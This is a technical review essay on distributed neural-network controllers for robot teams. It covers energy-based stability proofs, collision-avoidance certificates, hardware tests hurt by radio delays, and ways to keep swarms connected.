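Furieri and colleagues use conservation of energy to obtain stability. They consider *port-Hamiltonian* systems, which model each unit by the energy it stores, the energy it loses and the power it exchanges with others. Many mechanical and electrical systems fit this form. Let $V$ be the total energy stored in the units, and define the output $y$ so that $y^\top u$ is the power supplied by the action $u$. If $u$ is the force pushing a robot, $y$ is the robot's velocity.

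The controller is itself such a system, with an internal state $\xi$ and a stored energy $\Phi(\xi)$ that a neural network defines. It takes in $Ky$ and returns the action $u = -K^\top \nabla\Phi$. With $R$ and $R_c$ for the damping in the units and in the controller, the two energies change as

$$\dot V = -\nabla V^\top R\,\nabla V + y^\top u, \qquad \dot \Phi = -\nabla\Phi^\top R_c\,\nabla\Phi - y^\top u$$

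The power terms cancel, so the total energy $V + \Phi$ never increases and the trajectories stay bounded for any weights and any communication graph. To make the controller local, the designer sets the entries of $K$ and the controller's other matrices to zero between agents that share no link, and makes $\Phi$ a sum of one term per agent.

The controller's formulas contain no masses or other plant constants, so errors in those values do no harm, whereas a disturbance-based controller relies on exact values. However, the system has to be port-Hamiltonian, and its physical links have to transfer energy without creating any. The result is also weaker in one respect, because the states converge to a set in which no more energy is lost, and that set may contain more than one resting point.

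Furieri and colleagues tested this on 12 simulated robots that had to take up a formation within five seconds, each communicating with two others. They ran the simulation for ten times as long as the training horizon. A distributed neural network without the energy structure could destabilise the team after the horizon, but their controller did not. It also kept the team stable when they stopped training after 5% of the usual time. When they moved the starting positions slightly, robots collided in 5% of runs, even though stability was guaranteed.

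The proof is in continuous time, but a computer updates the controller in steps, which can create energy. *Neural Port-Hamiltonian Models for Nonlinear Distributed Control* (Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) discusses ways of computing these steps that preserve energy dissipation. It follows their paper from earlier that year, *Neural Distributed Controllers with Port-Hamiltonian Structures*, which extended the approach to a wider class of networks whose units dissipate energy and also bounded the gain.

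### Avoiding collisions

Two robots can collide and still come to rest, so the collisions in 5% of runs are consistent with the proof. Collision avoidance has to hold at every moment of the trajectory, and engineers often enforce it with a *control barrier function*, a function $h$ of the state that is positive where the system is safe. The controller has to keep $h$ from falling too fast near zero, for example by ensuring $\dot h \ge -h$. If $h$ is the gap between two robots in metres, they may close a gap of 1 metre at up to 1 metre per second and a gap of 10 centimetres at up to 10 centimetres per second, so the gap never reaches zero.

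The condition for a pair of robots involves both robots' actions, which is awkward for a distributed controller. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) notes this problem and trains a second network to choose safe actions from local data. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024), an improved version, makes $h$ a GNN that each agent evaluates on its own neighbourhood, and proves that one such function can certify a team of any size. A GNN trained with 8 agents could run on more than 1,000.

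The theorem requires a function that satisfies the condition everywhere, but training on sampled states produces only a candidate. In the tests with complicated nonlinear dynamics, the success rate rose from under 10% in the earlier version to over 55%, still far below what an exact certificate would guarantee.

The certificate also does not imply that the robots reach their goals. Zhang and colleagues assume a nominal controller that would take every agent to its goal if collisions did not matter, and train the GNN to stay close to it while remaining safe. Cao and Furieri object that this does not guarantee convergence. The earlier version, which switched between the nominal controller and a safe one, sometimes ended in deadlock. In a deadlock, two robots might stop face to face in a corridor, safely apart but never reaching their goals.

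## What happens on real robots?

A trained GNN can run on one computer that sends the robots their actions by radio. Such a test shows that the learned controller works with real motors and wheels, but the robots exchange no messages. How distributed a deployment was depends on where the network ran, how messages travelled, how the robots got their positions, and whether they shared a common clock.

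### One policy, run in four ways

Blumenkamp, Morad and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Real-World Multi-Robot Systems Running Decentralized GNN-Based Policies*, compared running the same GNN on a central computer and on the robots themselves. Five ground robots start in a cross formation, drive through a narrow gap in a wall and take up new positions on the other side. Each robot knows only its own position and goal, so it needs messages to avoid the others. The researchers trained the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulation where all messages arrive at once, and limited the GNN to one round of messages per time step.

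They ran each set-up 192 times. A run succeeded if every robot reached its goal without a collision.

| How the GNN ran | Successful runs | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| In simulation | 95.8% | 6.3 s |
| On one computer, all actions calculated together | 90.1% | 9.1 s |
| On one computer, a separate process for each robot | 85.9% | 9.1 s |
| On the robots, messages through a router | 59.4% | 9.8 s |
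| On the robots, messages sent directly | 70.3% | 9.9 s |

Success fell by about 6 percentage points when the policy moved from simulation to real robots under central control. When each robot's copy of the policy ran in a separate process, the copies were no longer in step, and success fell by another 4 points, which could be chance with this number of runs. Success fell much more with real radio messages, by 16 points when the robots sent them directly and by 27 points when the messages went through the router, where they competed with the position data for air time.

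In separate network tests with the software's default settings and 200 messages per second, only 44% of messages arrived. After tuning, about 84% arrived within 20 milliseconds and the rest were lost. When Blumenkamp and colleagues added delays to the simulation, success also fell sharply, while finishing times changed much less. They conclude that the robots' dynamics explain most of the extra time and that late messages cause the collisions. The margins are small, since two robots approaching each other, each at the top speed of 1.5 m/s, get 15 centimetres closer in 50 milliseconds, and a distance of 32 centimetres counted as a collision.

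### Coping with late and lost messages

One remedy is to avoid collisions without relying on messages. The two-level planner in *Graph Neural Planning and Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Communication-Constrained Unlabeled Motion Planning* did this on four real quadrotors. Its GNN set new goals once a second, while the steering controller ran 160 times a second and kept each quadrotor a safe distance from the nearest robots it could sense. A late message therefore delays a new goal but not an evasive move. The quadrotors safely formed every shape in the test at up to 0.5 m/s. When two obstacles blocked the way between shapes, the planner made two quadrotors swap places.

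These quadrotors have no common clock for their messages. In each of the two rounds, a robot waits until it has heard from all its neighbours, so the slowest link determines how long it waits. The GNN's calculation took 1 millisecond, but the whole process took between 51 and 134 milliseconds, depending on the robot. Because each robot waits for every neighbour, a lost message would stall the planner, while the fast controller would keep steering towards the old goal.

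Better radios also help. Zhou and colleagues placed three robots 1 to 7 metres apart and connected them with mesh radios, which need no router. With the best transport program they tried, 0.3% of 128-byte control messages were lost and the average delay was 4.8 milliseconds. Image messages of 3.15 megabytes took 2.7 seconds on average, and 11% of the packets were lost.

Even with a reliable radio, a policy can do worse on real robots than in simulation. Zhou and colleagues adapted the policy of Blumenkamp and colleagues to three ground robots that cannot drive sideways. The adapted policy succeeded in 80% of simulated runs and 60% of real ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to poor control of the robots' turning speed.

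In Zhou and colleagues' largest hardware test, five robots outdoors each had to choose a different goal. The robots covered 87% of the goals with 40-byte messages and 94% with 128-byte messages, and longer messages did not improve this. Zhou and colleagues report 20 runs, but 20 runs with five goals each can only yield whole percentages, so figures such as 93.92% must come from a larger set of runs, probably simulated ones.

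A third remedy is to train with bad messages. *EgoSwarm* was trained with simulated delays, lost packets and missing data, which may explain why heavy message loss lowered its robots' performance by only 5.5 percentage points. Those robots also see their partners through their own cameras, so they depend less on messages than the robots at the gap in the wall. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (2026) finds that few methods can cope with noisy messages.

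### Twenty drones outdoors

The largest field test among these systems comes from Agarwal, Vatnsdal and colleagues (2023), in *A Scalable Multi-Robot Framework for Decentralized and Asynchronous Perception-Action-Communication Loops*. The version revised in September 2026 reports flights with up to 20 quadrotors. Even the parts of one robot's controller run at different rates:

1. The perception module turns the robot's local view into a short list of numbers, 5 times a second.
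2. The communication module broadcasts the robot's message and stores the newest message from each neighbour.
3. The GNN combines the stored messages 2.5 times a second and then deletes them, so that it never uses an old message again.
4. The action module turns the GNN's output into a velocity, which the flight controller reads 10 times a second.

The modules exchange data through buffers, and each uses the newest data available. Running the GNN slowly leaves 0.4 seconds to collect messages. A drone with a top speed of 1.25 m/s moves at most half a metre in that time.

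The drones have to spread out over an area in which some places matter more than others. They try to minimize the squared distance from each point to the drone responsible for it, weighted by the point's importance and summed over all points. Each drone senses a 4 by 4 metre patch and uses messages from drones within 16 metres. The GNN learned to imitate a central algorithm that has information about the whole area. The flights were real, but a computer generated the importance values, so the drones' cameras were not used.

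The cost fell as the team grew from 6 to 9, 10 and 20 drones over the same area, as it did in simulation. Simulated teams did best at about 40 drones. Their cost rose beyond that, while the central algorithm kept improving up to 100 drones, so Agarwal and colleagues attribute this rise to the policy rather than the task. The area stayed the same size, so large teams were far denser than any in training.

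Costs varied a lot between flights, ending at 0.29, 0.33 and 0.51 in three flights of 10 drones from the same starting positions. Satellite positioning was typically off by 1 to 2 metres. Costs varied about as much across three different areas as across these repeated flights, so one flight per condition cannot reveal small effects.

Agarwal and colleagues tested departures, arrivals and controlled message loss only in simulation. When they removed 10 of 32 drones, starting from the middle of the team, the others recovered 46% of the lost coverage within a minute. When they removed 24 at random, the remaining 8 recovered less than 10%. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a smaller team cannot cover the area as well. When 8 or 16 drones joined a settled team of 16, the coverage cost fell by about half and came close to that of a team that had started at full size.

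To simulate message loss, they dropped each link at random at every step. A team of 20 drones kept performing its task even at high loss rates, because the drones started close together and had many more links than they needed. With no messages at all, the team took 107 seconds to reach only 70% of its usual performance. Real losses may be worse than random ones, since an overloaded network can fail on many links at once. In the real flights, the network had trouble carrying the traffic of 20 drones, yet the gap between flight and simulation was smaller than with 10.

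### What still came from outside the team

In all four systems in the table, the GNN ran on the robots, but most of them relied on outside equipment for something else.

| System | Robots | Messages | Positions | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenkamp and colleagues | 5 on the ground | directly between robots | outside tracking system | no common clock |
| *Graph Neural Planning and Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Communication-Constrained Unlabeled Motion Planning* | 4 in the air | between robots | cameras around the room | robots wait for each other |
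| Zhou and colleagues, navigation | 3 on the ground | mesh radios | on-board sensors | each robot at its own pace |
| Agarwal and colleagues | up to 20 in the air | two Wi-Fi routers | satellites | each module at its own rate |

A router brings back the single point of failure. An outside tracking system gives every robot an accurate position in a shared coordinate system, which a team in a forest or a collapsed building would not have.

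The word "decentralised" doesn't always describe how a controller was tested. In earlier flights, Chen and colleagues ran their flocking controller on teams of 4, 5 and 6 palm-sized drones, which started at random places, avoided an obstacle and formed a flock behind it. The drones used Crazyswarm, which Blumenkamp and colleagues describe as centrally controlled, and base stations supplied the positions. The flights are evidence that the learned accelerations suit real drones, but hardly any evidence about communication.

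In simulation, Chen and colleagues compared their controller with a version that uses only immediate neighbours. With 20 robots, the immediate-neighbour version finished 17 of 20 runs without a collision, while the full version finished all 20. With 50 robots, the immediate-neighbour version still finished 19 of 20 runs, but its robots were on average 21.6 metres from their leader, compared with 1.2 metres for the full version. The completion rate did not reflect this failure because scattered robots seldom collide.

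Some recent work tries to remove the outside help. In *Implicit Virtual Leader* (2026), each robot runs a GNN that estimates its teammates' relative positions from camera images. One estimate takes about 8 milliseconds on real hardware, and this hardly changes between 2 and 12 robots. Three ground robots drove through a tunnel in formation, with the two followers relying only on the GNN and the robot in front still getting its position from motion capture.

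*Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* reports a similar compromise with three tiny drones, two of which chase the third. The researchers measured the starting positions by hand to set up a common coordinate system, and the drones then tracked their movements with their own sensors. When the researchers disabled one pursuer 30 steps into a 100-step run, the other kept chasing without retraining.

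Controllers for other kinds of network are further from deployment. Gao and colleagues tested theirs for Wi-Fi access points on computer-generated networks with artificial traffic. It performed almost as well as a central neural network, and the gap nearly disappeared when every access point could receive signals from all the others, because each then had complete information. But their networks link any two access points with the same probability, while real interference depends on distance and walls. They also did not compare it with TurboCA, a commercial method tuned on data from millions of real access points.

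### When the team splits

The robot tests above placed few demands on the communication graph. The radios used by Blumenkamp and colleagues could reach 20 metres, but the software ignored senders more than 2 metres away. The drones used by Agarwal and colleagues likewise ignored messages from beyond 16 metres, although the routers served the whole team. Teams in actual use may move out of radio range altogether.

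This is serious because small, fast groups can escape from the flock, as Tolstaya and colleagues saw in simulation. Each robot compares itself only with the neighbours in range, so if every member of the escaped group flies 1 m/s faster than the main flock, the relative velocities within each group are still zero. The controller has no error to correct, and the gap grows by 60 metres every minute. The central expert would still detect the difference and correct it.

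By a rough calculation, the simulated quadrotors had little margin for staying in radio range. They started 4.8 metres apart, and their radios reached 9 metres. In the worst case, two neighbours fly apart at 6 m/s along each axis. If both brake at the limit of 3 m/s², they stop separating after one second, 8.4 metres apart. If they react one control interval (0.12 seconds) late, they end up 9.3 metres apart and lose the link.

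*Learning Decentralized Swarms Using Rotation Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* notes that classical proofs of flocking require the communication graph to stay connected, and that controllers without a fixed graph struggle to keep it connected. Owerko and colleagues simulated a different task and found that their transformer performed worse as the graph became more disconnected.

Linking each robot to its nearest neighbours, however far away they are, does not always keep the network connected. The four quadrotors, which each link to two neighbours, cannot split because a separate group needs at least three members. Six robots following the same rule can form two groups of three with no link between them.

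Another approach is to make connectivity a condition of training. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) trains four simulated robots to pass through two rows of obstacles while staying connected for the whole run. It checks this by joining the robots with the shortest possible tree of straight lines between them. The team is connected exactly when the longest line in the tree is within radio range, here 3.5 metres with a 5% safety buffer. Robots at 0, 3, 6 and 10 metres along a line fail the test because the last gap is 4 metres. The check needs every robot's position, which a simulator can supply during training.

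Control engineers also use *algebraic connectivity*, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, which is zero exactly when the network has split. For five robots in a line it is 0.38, and linking the two ends to form a ring raises it to 1.38. A controller can act when the value gets too low, but the value depends on every link, so a distributed team has to estimate it through messages. *Connectivity Maintenance and Recovery for Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (2025) builds connectivity into a motion planner that also reconnects teams that start out disconnected.

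Prevention fails if enough robots break down at once, so *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms* (2026) trains a GNN policy to reunite a drone swarm split by large-scale failures. Trained only on swarms of 20 drones, the policy reconnected swarms of up to 500. These results come from simulation, and the paper leaves obstacles, continuing failures and tighter limits on the drones' computers for future work.
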